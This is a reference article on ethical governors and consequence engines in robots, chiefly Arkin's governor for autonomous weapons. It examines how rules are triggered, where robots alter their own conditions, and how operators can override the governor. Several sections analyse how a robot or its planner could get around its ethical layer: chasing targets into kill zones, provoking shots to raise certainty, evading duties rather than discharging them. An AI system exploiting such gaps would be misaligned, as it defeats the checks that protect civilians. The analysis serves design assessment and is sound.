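# Ethical governors and consequence engines in robots: what triggers their rules, and whether they allow for the robot's own influence

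## Ethical layers and the conditions that set off their rules

An ethical layer is a separate component of a robot's control software that checks the robot's proposed actions on ethical grounds and can block or replace them. The two best-known designs are the *ethical governor* and the *consequence engine*. Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology presented the ethical governor in 2009, with funding from the US Army Research Office. It was meant to keep an autonomous weapon within the laws of war and the rules of engagement for its mission, and the prototype ran on a simulated unmanned aircraft. Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory developed the consequence engine. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) aimed for a robot that would not only be safe but would sometimes risk damage to itself to keep someone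 else from harm. They tested the idea on small wheeled robots, with a second robot standing in for the person (a proxy human).

The governor tests a proposed lethal action against stored prohibitions and obligations. The consequence engine simulates each action open to the robot and compares the predicted outcomes. Both must first determine whether a given rule applies to the situation. A rule against attacking hospitals has no effect until the software registers that there is a hospital. Because a robot moves about, pushes things, talks to people and points its own sensors, it creates some of the facts that determine whether its rules apply. Anyone who builds or assesses an ethical layer needs to know whether it accounts for this influence.

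Credit for the first system depends on what counts as one. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, report that the field generally credits Arkin's group with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, credits the first rule-based ethical governor to Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, who used formal logic in 2006. Arkin later adapted his governor for healthcare, where it monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their carers and intervenes when it detects cues such as raised voices. New versions were still appearing in 2026.

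### Where the layer sits

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, describe an ordinary robot controller as having three levels. The top level sets long-term goals, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle level turns a goal into tasks, such as following the corridor and opening the door, and the lowest turns tasks into movements, such as raising an arm or turning a wrist joint. Most controllers fit this description, though it leaves out a lot. Vanderelst and Winfield add a fourth level, the Ethical Layer, which evaluates what the other three propose before the robot does it. Arkin's governor could equally be called an ethical layer.

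They concede that a designer could spread the same checks through the existing levels, and that humans probably do something similar. They keep the layer separate for engineering reasons. A checker that runs just before execution works as a fail-safe, and an assessor can examine a separate checker, or even verify it formally, without having to do the same for the whole robot.

Arkin took the word *governor* from the device that James Watt fitted to the steam engine. Its weighted arms spin with the engine and swing outward as it speeds up, which closes the steam valve and keeps the speed within set bounds. Arkin wanted the same arrangement with ethical bounds. The comparison accurately describes where the component goes, since both devices are added to a machine that would run without them. However, Watt's governor is designed to respond to the engine's own speed, while an ethical governor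 responds to facts about the surroundings, such as where a target is standing. The analogy does not cover the case in which the robot drove the target there.

The two groups attached their layers differently. Arkin's sits between the controller and the actuators, as a deliberate bottleneck through which every lethal command has to pass. Winfield's consequence engine runs in parallel. The robot works normally without it, and the engine acts only to moderate the choice of the next action. Winfield stressed on the robotics site Robohub that the engine only rules actions out and does not steer the robot. Most of the layers Dennis and Fisher surveyed are reactive, in that they veto or rank whatever the controller offers. However, they saw the need for a proactive layer most plainly in the consequence engine, because the purpose of its experiments is to divert the robot from its task.

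Both descriptions are accurate because the two versions considered different numbers of options. In the 2014 version, the engine evaluated a whole grid of possible destinations, so vetoing all but one amounted to ordering the robot to go there. The 2017 version received only a few options from the underlying controller. A layer that can only reject options cannot bring about a rescue that the controller never proposed, so the controller had to have some ethics built into it already.

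### A rule as a condition and a verdict

Each rule in an ethical layer has two parts, a triggering condition and a verdict. The triggering condition is what must be true for the rule to apply. The verdict forbids an action, requires it, or ranks it above the alternatives. For example, one prohibition in Arkin's governor applies when the robot has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Its verdict is that the robot may not use lethal force.

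A recent governor for robot arms shows how much an ethical layer depends on the condition that triggers its rule. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a system in which a small language model reads a written description of the task and estimates the probability that the task is ethically unsafe. The software multiplies that probability by 0.6, adds two smaller terms for the uncertainty and spread of the estimate, and compares the total with a threshold. If the total reaches the threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose. That verdict is sensible, but on held-out examples the classifier was right only about 73 per cent of the time, and it passed as acceptable 419 of the 1,285 examples that should have raised concern, roughly a third. With that condition, a layer would still let many such tasks through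 even if its verdict were faultless.

Builders have generally paid more attention to the verdicts than to how the evidence for them is gathered. Dennis and Fisher point out that governors first assemble evidence and then reason from it, and that consequence engines in effect do the same with their simulations. But in the case studies of the governors and of two related systems, the evidence stage was either very simple or an "oracle" that supplied the facts ready-made.

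Conditions also differ in what they are about. Nallur lists the state of the agent, the state of the world and the agent's behaviour, but sorting conditions by time is more useful for the problem of a robot that changes its own conditions. A condition can concern the present state, such as the target being near a cemetery now; a predicted outcome, such as the person falling into the hole if the robot stays where it is; or the history so far, which may include what the robot did. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) uses histories. Each norm has an activation condition, an action that it governs and a deadline, and it comes into force when the activation condition occurs in the agent's sequence of actions. In one example, the agent must block the main road within five units of time after detecting an earthquake.

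Any of these can leave out the robot's own influence. The present state does not show what caused it, so a convoy beside a hospital looks the same whether it drove there unprompted or fled there from the robot. A prediction depends on what the software assumes the robot will do next. A history can account for the robot's earlier moves only if something recorded them and the rule refers to them. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of governors and consequence engines, that they judge single actions or short plans when the trouble may lie in the accumulated course of behaviour. The paper offers only illustrative results for its alternative and marks the older designs as partly addressing the problem, but its description of what those designs check seems fair.

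*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which formalises the obligations of self-driving vehicles, defines a conditional obligation by discarding every possible future in which the condition fails and comparing the actions over the futures that remain. This excludes any action that is certain to make the condition false. The plain form, "if the condition holds, the vehicle ought to do A", is not equivalent, because its "ought" ranks actions over all futures. The difference matters when the vehicle can affect the condition. Under the plain form, an action that ends the condition is still compared with the others, and it ranks highest if it leads to good enough futures. The conditional obligation leaves that action out, so it specifies the best conduct while the condition lasts but does not settle whether the vehicle may end it.

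### Conditions that the robot alters itself

A self-altered condition is a triggering condition that the robot's own action has made true or false. The clearest early example is in Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot" (1947), reprinted in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950). In Asimov's stories, the First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by failing to act, to let one come to harm. A research base has ordered some robots without the second clause, because ordinary ones kept interfering with staff who worked near radiation. Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist, explains to a doubting colleague that such a robot could drop a heavy weight over a man without breaking the modified law, because it would know that it was strong and quick enough to snatch the weight away in time. Once it had let go, the robot would be "no longer the active medium", since gravity would be moving the weight, and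 it could change its mind and stand still. The colleague calls this a stretch of imagination, and no robot in the story does it.

When the robot lets go of the weight, the condition "this action will injure someone" is false because the prediction includes the catch. A second later, the action being checked is standing still, and the condition "the robot is injuring someone" is false because the robot has already let go. Both checks are correct by their own terms, but the man dies. The robot made the second condition false by letting go, and the first prediction relied on a catch that no rule required. Restoring the missing clause would fix this because the robot would have to catch the weight no matter who had dropped it. A rule that took the robot's past actions into account would also fix it, because having dropped the weight would count against standing still.

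A robot can alter a triggering condition in at least five ways. The list is original to this reference and is meant for checking a design against them one at a time.

1. The proposed action itself. Whether a bomb damages a hospital depends partly on where the aircraft releases it, so the action under review helps to decide whether the prohibition applies to it.
2. An earlier move. The robot has already let go of the weight, or has driven so far away that it can no longer reach the person in danger.
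3. Its influence on people. Vanderelst and Winfield gave their robot a duty to obey spoken orders. A robot that coaxed someone into giving an order would have brought that duty about.
4. What it senses or records. In the earthquake example the activation condition is an action of the agent's own, the act of detecting. An agent that never looks never comes under the duty to block the road.
5. The rule's settings. If the software that runs the robot arm could raise the risk threshold, a task with an unchanged score would go ahead.

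Better sensors would help only with gaps in what the robot senses. A layer with perfect knowledge of the present would still miss the robot's earlier move, because by then the person really is out of reach. None of these routes requires anything like a motive. A robot on an ordinary errand can drive out of range of a rescue, and a planner that searches for any plan the layer will approve may well find these routes.

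### Discharge and evasion

Forbidding the robot to change the conditions of its own rules would not solve the problem, because doing its duty usually changes them. In the experiment by Winfield and colleagues, the robot heads for its goal until the engine predicts that the proxy human will reach a hole in the floor. The robot then crosses the proxy human's path, the proxy human turns aside, and the robot resumes heading for its goal. The robot has made the condition of its duty to rescue false by discharge, meaning that the duty ends because the robot has done what the duty is for.

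A robot evades a duty when it makes the duty stop applying without achieving the duty's purpose. Suppose a robot has a duty to rescue someone only while a rescue is possible. If it moves out of range, rescue becomes impossible and the duty ends, but the person still comes to harm.

Designers can hardly leave such conditions out, since a robot that had to attempt impossible rescues would wreck itself for nothing. "Little Lost Robot" includes this case too. The modified robot is hiding among sixty-two ordinary ones, whose First Law is complete. Calvin's team drops a weight towards a man after telling the robots that live cables will destroy any of them that tries to reach him, and none of them moves. The ordinary robots explain that they couldn't have saved him because they would have died on the way. The missing clause was therefore only part of the problem. Even with the clause in place,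 the duty depends on whether the robot can reach the man, and somebody can alter that condition too, as the humans did here. But the robots had heard the argument from another robot the night before, and Calvin suspects that the modified robot persuaded the rest.

Discharging a duty and evading it both make the rule's triggering condition false, so the rule stops applying, and the condition alone can't show which has happened. Telling them apart requires checking whether whatever the duty protects is safe. The designer must therefore give the layer a statement of the rule's purpose as well as its condition. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield answered the title question about his own robot with "not very", because it follows harm-minimisation rules that its builders hard-coded and cannot justify its decisions afterwards.

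Some cases will be awkward even when the rule's purpose is written down. If a robot covers the hole before anyone comes near it, the duty never arises, and most people would think this better than a rescue. Locking the person in a room also keeps them out of the hole, and a rule whose only stated purpose is to prevent falls would allow both.

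## How Arkin's ethical governor decides that a rule applies

Each rule in Arkin's governor states its triggering condition as a short logical formula, which an assessor can read without knowing the rest of the software. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes the prototype. Suppose the simulated aircraft has found a group of enemy soldiers and its ordinary controller proposes to fire on them. Most of the work of deciding whether a rule applies happens before the formula is evaluated, in the software that determines whether its terms are true.

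### From a proposed attack to a list of facts

The controller's proposal goes first to the *evidence generator*. This module also receives the robot's perceptions, information about the target, and mission data such as the boundaries of the kill zones, where the mission allows attacks. The design also gives it intelligence from the Global Information Grid, the US military's information network.

In the design, the perceptual system describes each thing it detects with a pair (p, λ), where p is a perceptual class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and λ measures how certain the system is of that class. Each class has a threshold, τ, which people must set before the mission. If λ meets the threshold, the target counts as "discriminated", meaning the system has distinguished it from the people and things it may not attack. If λ falls short, the robot may not attack, though the design would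 let it manoeuvre for a better look.

The evidence generator turns all this into plain assertions. For troops gathered in a cemetery, they include "Target Is Discriminated", "Target Within Killzone", "Target Is a Muster" (a gathering of troops) and "Target In Proximity of a Cultural Landmark". The generator posts them on the *evidence blackboard*, a shared store that the rest of the governor reads. Assertions have no degrees, so they don't include λ. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, certainties of 0.81 and 0.99 would produce the same assertion.

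The generator reworks the evidence every time the controller proposes a lethal action. If a target drives into a cemetery, it will count as near a landmark on the next cycle. The blackboard does not record why the target drove there, which matters if the aircraft chased it there.

### What a stored rule contains

The *constraint marshaller* next fetches the rules, which Arkin's team called constraints, from two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which can be changed only with "two-key" permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. The marshaller passes the constraints marked active to the *constraint interpreter*. Each constraint has seven fields, shown here for the prohibition that protects cultural landmarks.

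| Field | Cultural-landmark prohibition |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Activity | Active |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Classification | Left out of the published example; sorts constraints into classes such as discrimination and proportionality |
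| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The interpreter uses the logical form and ignores the two descriptions, which are there so that an operator can find out why the governor blocked an attack. The logical form doesn't quite match the text above it. The text forbids attacks on cultural property, whereas the formula forbids attacks on any identified target near such property, even with a weapon that would leave the property untouched. This is a cautious way to encode the law, but an assessor should read the formula as the programmer's rule.

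The formula also doesn't specify a distance. The evidence generator determines whether 50 metres or 500 counts as "within proximity" and what counts as a landmark. The prototype treated a cemetery as a landmark, although the description refers to buildings and historic monuments. Someone who audited only the constraint database would miss both decisions.

### The order of the tests

The constraint interpreter, a logic program written in Lisp, matches the assertions on the blackboard to the terms in each formula. It then runs the tests in a fixed order.

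1. The robot has authorisation for a lethal response, military necessity exists, and someone has accepted responsibility.
2. The robot has sufficiently discriminated the target.
3. Every active prohibition is false.
4. At least one active obligation is true.
5. Some way of attacking keeps the collateral damage proportionate.

Write A, N and R for the three parts of the first test, D for discrimination, F₁, F₂ and so on for the prohibitions, O₁, O₂ and so on for the obligations, and P for proportionality. The governor then lets the robot fire only if

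A ∧ N ∧ R ∧ D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ …) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ …) ∧ P

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

People supply much of the first test. Arkin told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that a human assigns the military necessity of a target. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) built a companion program, the responsibility advisor, and examined what happens when operators override the system. Arkin told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that an operator can stop an attack with the equivalent of a big red button. He said that forcing an attack the governor has refused requires two people's approval. The advisor explains the refusal, and military lawyers receive a message so that they can review the attack afterwards. The design therefore treats prohibitions as inviolable only for the software. The same project had surveyed soldiers, policymakers, roboticists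 and the public. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports that 59 per cent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it finds unethical.

The robot holds fire by default. If the mission's planners have written no obligation, the fourth test fails and the robot doesn't attack, even when an attack would break no prohibition. When any test fails, the last component, the *lethality permitter*, blocks the lethal command before it reaches the actuators. In the prototype, the aircraft then resumes its mission. The governor also reports which constraint failed, so that the planning software or a human commander can try something else.

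A broad obligation weakens this default. One obligation in the demonstration, "Enemy convoys must be engaged", applies to every enemy convoy the robot identifies. With an obligation that broad in force, the fourth test stops very little, and restraint depends on the other tests.

Missing information also has opposite effects on obligations and prohibitions. The governor blocks an attack if no reason to fire has been established. But if the interpreter treats a missing assertion as false, as programs of this kind usually do, then a church that nobody has put on the map triggers no prohibition and so doesn't stop the attack.

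The order of the tests matters too. The landmark formula requires the target to be discriminated, so for an unidentified target the formula is false and the prohibition doesn't apply. This is harmless in Arkin's governor because the second test has already stopped the attack. But if a developer copied the rule into a system without that earlier test, it would protect a church when the target was a known enemy but not when the target was unidentified.

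The algorithm has a separate branch for an enemy who has surrendered or been wounded. The robot is to treat such a person as a non-combatant and notify friendly forces to take them prisoner. This assumes that the robot can recognise a surrender. The philosopher Robert Sparrow said the published literature had hardly discussed whether it could.

### Weighing the collateral damage

An attack that passes the first four tests goes to the *collateral damage estimator*. Arkin's team based this component on the Principle of Double Intention, from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. The principle requires an attacker not only to avoid intending harm to civilians but also to actively try to reduce it and accept the sacrifices involved.

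The estimator starts with the most effective weapon and considers every release position from which that weapon would neutralise the target. It checks the prohibitions again at each position and discards the position if any of them applies. For each remaining position it estimates the "carnage", meaning the structural damage and the casualties, and it keeps the position with the least. If that carnage is still too great for the target's importance, or if the prohibitions have ruled out every position, the estimator repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon has an acceptable position, the governor suppresses the attack.

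What counts as too much depends on the military necessity of the target, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage tolerated (none, low, medium or high) |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Arkin and his co-authors described these values as purely hypothetical, so the match between levels 3 and 4 probably has no significance. At level 5 no amount of damage is too much, so only the prohibitions limit harm. The level that a human assigned to the target can therefore affect the decision more than anything the estimator calculates.

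The search also falls somewhat short of the principle of double intention, which, taken strictly, would require comparing all the weapons before choosing one. The estimator instead minimises carnage for one weapon at a time and stops at the first weapon whose best position is tolerable. It therefore doesn't test the less effective weapons that remain, though one of them might have neutralised the target with less harm.

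### Two simulated attacks

Arkin's team ran a series of scenarios in MissionLab, their laboratory's software for specifying and simulating robot missions, and described two of them in detail. In both, the aircraft flies a set route and may attack musters of soldiers, small convoys and tanks only if the targets are inside one of two kill zones. The targets have a military necessity of 2. The team set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have proposals to check. They expected a fielded robot to have ethical limits inside the controller as well.

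In the first scenario, enemy soldiers are attending a funeral in a cemetery inside the first kill zone. In the second, an enemy convoy is in the second kill zone, with a hospital a short distance to its west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south.

| Condition | Muster in the cemetery | Convoy near the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised, necessary, responsibility accepted | True (given) | True (given) |
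| Target discriminated | True | True |
| Prohibition: target outside the kill zones | False | False |
| Prohibition: target discriminated and near a cultural landmark | **True** | False |
| Prohibition: attack on a hospital | False | False |
| Every prohibition false | **False** | True |
| At least one obligation true | Not reached | True |
| Proportionate release position exists | Not reached | True |
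| Verdict | Suppressed | Allowed |

One prohibition that applies is enough to protect the mourners. The governor takes no account of the funeral itself. None of the prohibitions that Arkin and his co-authors listed for these scenarios mentions mourners, and the governor would have considered any civilians among them only in the estimator, which the attack never reached. It might have permitted an attack on the same soldiers holding the same ceremony in an open field.

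The attack passes the third test even though the hospital stands close to the convoy. The cemetery rule is triggered by the target's location, while the hospital rule is triggered if the attack would damage the building, which depends on where the aircraft releases the bomb. The governor therefore considers the hospital rule during the estimator's search.

| Release position | Hospital damaged | Apartment building damaged | Result |
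|---|---|---|---|
| Blast reaches the hospital | True | Makes no difference | Rejected: breaks a prohibition |
| Blast reaches the apartment building | False | True | Rejected: too much damage for necessity 2 |
| Position chosen | False | False | Allowed |

Even with the chosen position, the bomb might kill the people in the taxi, because the search found no position that removed all risk to non-combatants and the table allows low collateral damage at level 2. No specific prohibition covers the apartment building, which is protected only because the level is 2. At level 5 the table would no longer rule out hitting it, although the search for the least carnage might still direct the bomb elsewhere.

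These verdicts depend heavily on how the programmers phrased the conditions. The evidence generator could produce an assertion that the target was near a medical facility. If the hospital rule had been written in the same form as the landmark rule, that assertion would have triggered it, and the governor would have suppressed the attack on the convoy before checking any release positions. Nothing in the laws of war as the team summarised them explains why a cemetery should get wider protection than a hospital. An assessor would want to know whether the difference was deliberate.

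### The assumption about telling targets apart

The demonstration is limited evidence because it shows only that the program reaches the intended verdict in two scenes when the facts on the blackboard are correct. The damage figures, like the table, were hypothetical, and the published account of the scenarios gives no error rates. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged the largest gap when they called it a major assumption that a machine could tell targets apart accurately, and attach a measure of uncertainty, in the confusion of battle.

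In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at Sheffield, treated that assumption as the governor's central problem. He called the governor a "back-end system" that relied entirely on information from systems other people had yet to develop, and he doubted that they could develop them. Sensors might establish that something was a human being but not much more. Programmers had no definition of a civilian to work from, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines one only as a person who is not a combatant. Even with good sensors, a machine would lack the common sense and battlefield awareness that soldiers use to interpret what they see. His example was the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that dives onto enemy radars and cannot tell whether a radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school.

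Sharkey had a separate objection about proportionality. He thought software could handle what he called the easy problem, choosing and aiming a weapon to limit the damage. The hard problem is deciding whether to use force at all, given the civilian lives at stake and the expected military advantage, and he wanted that decision to stay with an accountable commander.

Some of this criticism goes too far. The 2009 prototype had an inference engine, the constraint interpreter, although Sharkey wrote that the system had none. He may mainly have meant common-sense reasoning, which the interpreter did not do. He was more accurate about proportionality. The estimator solves the easy problem, but the prototype handles the hard one by looking up a human's necessity rating in a table. A person therefore makes the judgement in advance, and in the demonstration one rating covered all the small enemy groups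 in the mission area.

Arkin had already answered the general charge in 2010, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, which listed better discrimination between combatants and non-combatants among the "daunting problems remaining". He claimed only that robots could do better than human soldiers, not that they would ever be perfect. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. It might eventually have better sensors than people do and combine information from more sources, and it would have no fear or anger to distort its judgement. To show how human soldiers behave, he cited a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily.

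Much of this does not address Sharkey's point about whether a robot could recognise civilians. Fear, anger and mistreatment concern what soldiers do to people, often people they have correctly recognised as civilians. Only the arguments about sensors and pooled information bear on recognition. Arkin's best argument is the one about holding fire, which the governor's certainty threshold puts into practice. But the threshold helps only if the certainty measure is sound. If a classifier labels a farmer with a shovel as a combatant and gives that label a high enough certainty score, the error will pass even a high threshold.

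In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow argued that accepting a weapon because it makes fewer wrongful attacks than people do relies on a controversial and essentially consequentialist morality, which judges actions by their results. But he agreed that confining such weapons to narrow settings could make discrimination much easier. Similarly, in his interview with Weng, Arkin recommended such systems only for narrow tasks, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, and for high-intensity war between states rather than counter-insurgency.

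The dispute continues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), which objects that critics treat reliability as a simple measure that is easy to obtain. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) reports that uncertainty in targeting was still a significant topic of discussion between lawyers and engineers at a symposium in May 2025. A governor's logic and its perception therefore need separate tests, and the 2009 work provides evidence only about the logic.

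### What became of the governor

No military appears to have fielded the ethical governor. The Army Research Office funded the project with a three-year, $300,000 grant. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers in his position hand in their results and hear little or nothing back. He later said that the system was never intended for the field and that the project ended around 2010. In a 2017 paper for the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), he estimated that battlefield use of this kind of technology was probably "a decade or two away". By then his group had moved on to the healthcare version.

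*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by Arkin, Wagner and two colleagues, reuses the scene of the convoy beside the hospital, which has outlasted the software, as a test case for scoring other weapons. The work is funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which has a programme called ASIMOV that aims to evaluate the "ethical readiness" of autonomous systems as well as their technical ability (ASU News, *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, 2025). Arkin and his colleagues plan to simulate many variants of the scene and combine three things into a score: how ethically difficult the case is, what the weapon is specified to do, and how it behaves in the simulation. A score of 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers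 mark improvements on that minimum, and an added letter can mark conduct beyond what the law requires, such as double intention. They had no scores to report yet. The publication list on Arkin's web page, *Ronald Craig Arkin*, includes an April 2026 conference paper by the same four people on how to measure the ethical difficulty of such cases.

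## Checking the governor against conditions the robot has changed

Even with accurate perception and sound logic, the governor could produce a bad verdict if the robot had created the facts on the blackboard. The two simulated attacks don't test for this, because in both the aircraft comes across its targets while flying a set route. The four cases that follow include the robot's own influence. They are a hard test for a research prototype. In the conclusions of his 2007 design report, which Schneier (2008) reprinted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision", but anyone who reuses the design will also reproduce its gaps.

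### A convoy chased into the kill zone

Suppose one enemy convoy drives into a kill zone unprompted. The aircraft finds a second convoy outside the zone and makes low passes until the drivers flee into it. In both cases, the controller then proposes to fire.

The governor would treat the two convoys identically, because the blackboard holds only current facts. Once both convoys are inside the zone, each is discriminated, within the kill zone and subject to the obligation to engage enemy convoys. Some of the evidence generator's inputs come close to recording the robot's influence. It receives the controller's proposed action, but by now that action is to fire. It also receives motor data, which might show that the aircraft is flying close behind the convoy, but none of the published constraints has a term for this. An outside intelligence report could mention the chase if someone had watched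 it and a programmer had written a matching assertion.

The chase itself never comes up for review. The governor examines lethal actions, and a low pass without firing isn't one.

The governor's messages could make the chase more likely. When the controller first proposes to attack the second convoy, outside the boundary, the governor blocks the attack and reports to the planning software which constraint failed. A planner that searched for any way to satisfy that constraint would identify from that report that the convoy's position was the only obstacle. The simulated aircraft resumed its mission after a refusal, so it could not have used the report this way, but a more capable planner might.

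Whether the chase is objectionable depends on why the mission's planners drew the zone. Armies routinely manoeuvre their enemies onto ground where they can attack them. The chase is consistent with the boundary's purpose if the planners drew it to keep bombs away from the villages outside, but not if they meant to spare forces that were leaving the area. The stored rule contains only the boundary, so the governor would allow the attack either way.

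### Choosing where to release the weapon

The collateral damage estimator takes account of something the robot is about to do. It checks the prohibitions at release positions the aircraft has not yet reached, using each weapon's expected effects. These are some of the hypothetical figures Arkin's team used for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles.

| Weapon | Effectiveness | Radius for harm to combatants | Radius for harm to non-combatants | Radius for structural damage |
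|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

Suppose the hospital is 300 feet west of the convoy. A GBU-12 that landed on the convoy would damage the hospital, so the prohibition applies. If the bomb landed 250 feet east of the convoy instead, it would be 550 feet from the hospital, beyond the radius for structural damage, and the convoy would still be well within the radius for harm to combatants. The prohibition would no longer apply because of the release position the robot chose. The robot would still have met its duty, since the hospital would not be damaged.

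The people near the hospital are less well protected. At 550 feet, they would be far inside the 2,000-foot radius for harm to non-combatants. The hospital prohibition depends on damage to the building, so any injuries to people nearby would count only towards the estimate of carnage.

The estimator predicts the effects of one action, the release of the weapon, and assumes that everyone else stays put. The taxi in the demonstration was stationary, but a real driver might see the aircraft turn and speed off towards the hospital, or families might run out of the apartment building. The governor updates its evidence whenever the controller proposes to fire, so it could account for such changes up to the moment of release, but not while the bomb is falling. The search would not reveal the earlier chase either, because it varies the position of the aircraft, and the convoy is inside the kill zone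 at every position it tries.

### Acting to become more certain

Arkin's team suggested that a robot too uncertain of a target to fire could use "specific behavioral tactics" to raise its certainty. The robot would then be acting to make one of its own triggering conditions true.

This is harmless if the tactic only gives the robot a better view. Suppose the robot sees a man carrying something long and circles round to see whether it is a shovel or a rifle. The manoeuvre changes what the robot knows but not what the man does, and it can lower the robot's certainty as easily as raise it.

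A tactic that provokes the man is different. Suppose that a ground robot drives straight at him in the dark and he shoots at it. A combatant might well do that, but so might a farmer defending his house. How much the shot should count depends on how much more likely it was to come from a combatant:

odds after the shot = odds before the shot × (probability that a combatant would shoot ÷ probability that a civilian would shoot)

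Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot starts out 60 per cent certain that the man is a combatant, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and that the threshold for firing is 90 per cent. If nobody had provoked him, a combatant might be 30 times as likely as a civilian to shoot, so his shot would raise the odds to 45 to 1, or about 98 per cent. With a robot charging at him, a combatant might be only three times as likely to shoot. The odds would then rise to only 4.5 to 1, or about 82 per cent, and the robot should hold its fire. Software that treated the shot as unprovoked would clear the threshold by mistake. Arkin's team expected the governor to combine evidence probabilistically but had not settled how, so a developer could make it allow for the provocation, though nobody could tell from the condition "Target Is Discriminated" whether a developer had done so.

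The design does block one consequence of provocation. A human soldier who provokes a shot may then kill in self-defence. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argued in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that a robot needs no such excuse and must value civilian lives above its own continued existence. They conceded that builders might not give a robot this capability, but considered it a requirement for an ethical one. Under that rule, the robot would not be allowed to fire back at the farmer merely to save itself.

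The shot could still lead to his death in two ways. It might count as evidence that he is a combatant, as in the calculation above. Or it might endanger human soldiers nearby, and Arkin and colleagues left open the possibility that a robot could use force to defend them. If the robot's approach started the firefight, the threat to the soldiers would still be real, and it would be hard to argue that the robot should leave them undefended. The mistake would be the approach, which the governor never checked because it wasn't a lethal action.

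### Wounding a target and checking again

The governor's algorithm has a branch for a target who has surrendered or been wounded, and the robot's own fire may have wounded him. A wounded man who can no longer fight is entitled to protection whoever shot him, so checking only his present state gives the right answer here.

It is less clear whether the prototype would reach that branch. In the published algorithm, the governor reaches it only after finding that some prohibition applies, so the perceptual system must recognise the man's wound and an active prohibition must refer to it. If either condition fails, he remains an identified combatant in a kill zone, the obligation to attack still holds, and the controller can propose a second shot. The robot may also have made the wound harder to see by filling the area with smoke and dust.

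The branch also refers to a "previously identified target". This is the only part of the algorithm that depends on the past, since the software has to connect the man on the ground with the combatant it identified earlier. Arkin's team didn't describe where that connection would be stored, and the blackboard is not an obvious place for it. Neither of the two attacks they reported in detail reaches the branch.

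Arkin and colleagues tested the responsibility advisor, the companion program used to brief operators, on a real case of this kind. In a video from an Apache helicopter, the crew fires on three men who are planting a bomb, killing two and wounding the third. Someone then tells the pilot to kill the wounded man. When the researchers entered a similar mission, the advisor's output correctly described the duties owed to prisoners under the laws of war. The trial covered what an operator would read before take-off, not whether a governor could recognise the third man as wounded.

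The video also complicates a common argument for keeping people in control. Human Rights Watch claims in its *case against killer robots* (2012) that a person who empathises with someone will be more reluctant to harm them, and that a robot cannot empathise. That may be true on average, but in the video empathy did not stop somebody from ordering the killing.

### Conditions that people set

By design, the robot cannot change some of the conditions the governor checks: its own authorisation to use lethal force, the acceptance of responsibility, the target's military necessity and the stored laws of war.

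The responsibility advisor collects the operator's authorisation before the mission. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, which the software checks against a stand-in for the military's information network. They choose a mission from a library that a commander has already cleared. They then read each obligation, and any prohibition that has changed since their training, and tick a box to accept each one. After they type their name to accept responsibility, the advisor passes the constraints to the governor. Arkin and colleagues tested the program with an experimenter playing an untrained user and found that it displayed the right warnings. They were running further experiments on whether the warnings made users more likely to follow the law.

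A robot can't tick those boxes for itself, but the operator accepts the mission as they understand it before take-off, and the robot may change the situation afterwards. In his paper for UNODA, Arkin defined autonomy as the ability to choose and attack a target without further human intervention once someone has assigned the task. An operator who accepted "Enemy convoys must be engaged" may have pictured convoys driving into the kill zone of their own accord, but the authorisation would remain true throughout the chase.

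Operators can also intervene during the flight. The governor normally sets a variable called Permission-to-Fire, and an operator's override reverses it through an exclusive OR operation.

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Weapons disabled |
| Do not fire | On | Weapons enabled |
| Fire | Off | Weapons enabled |
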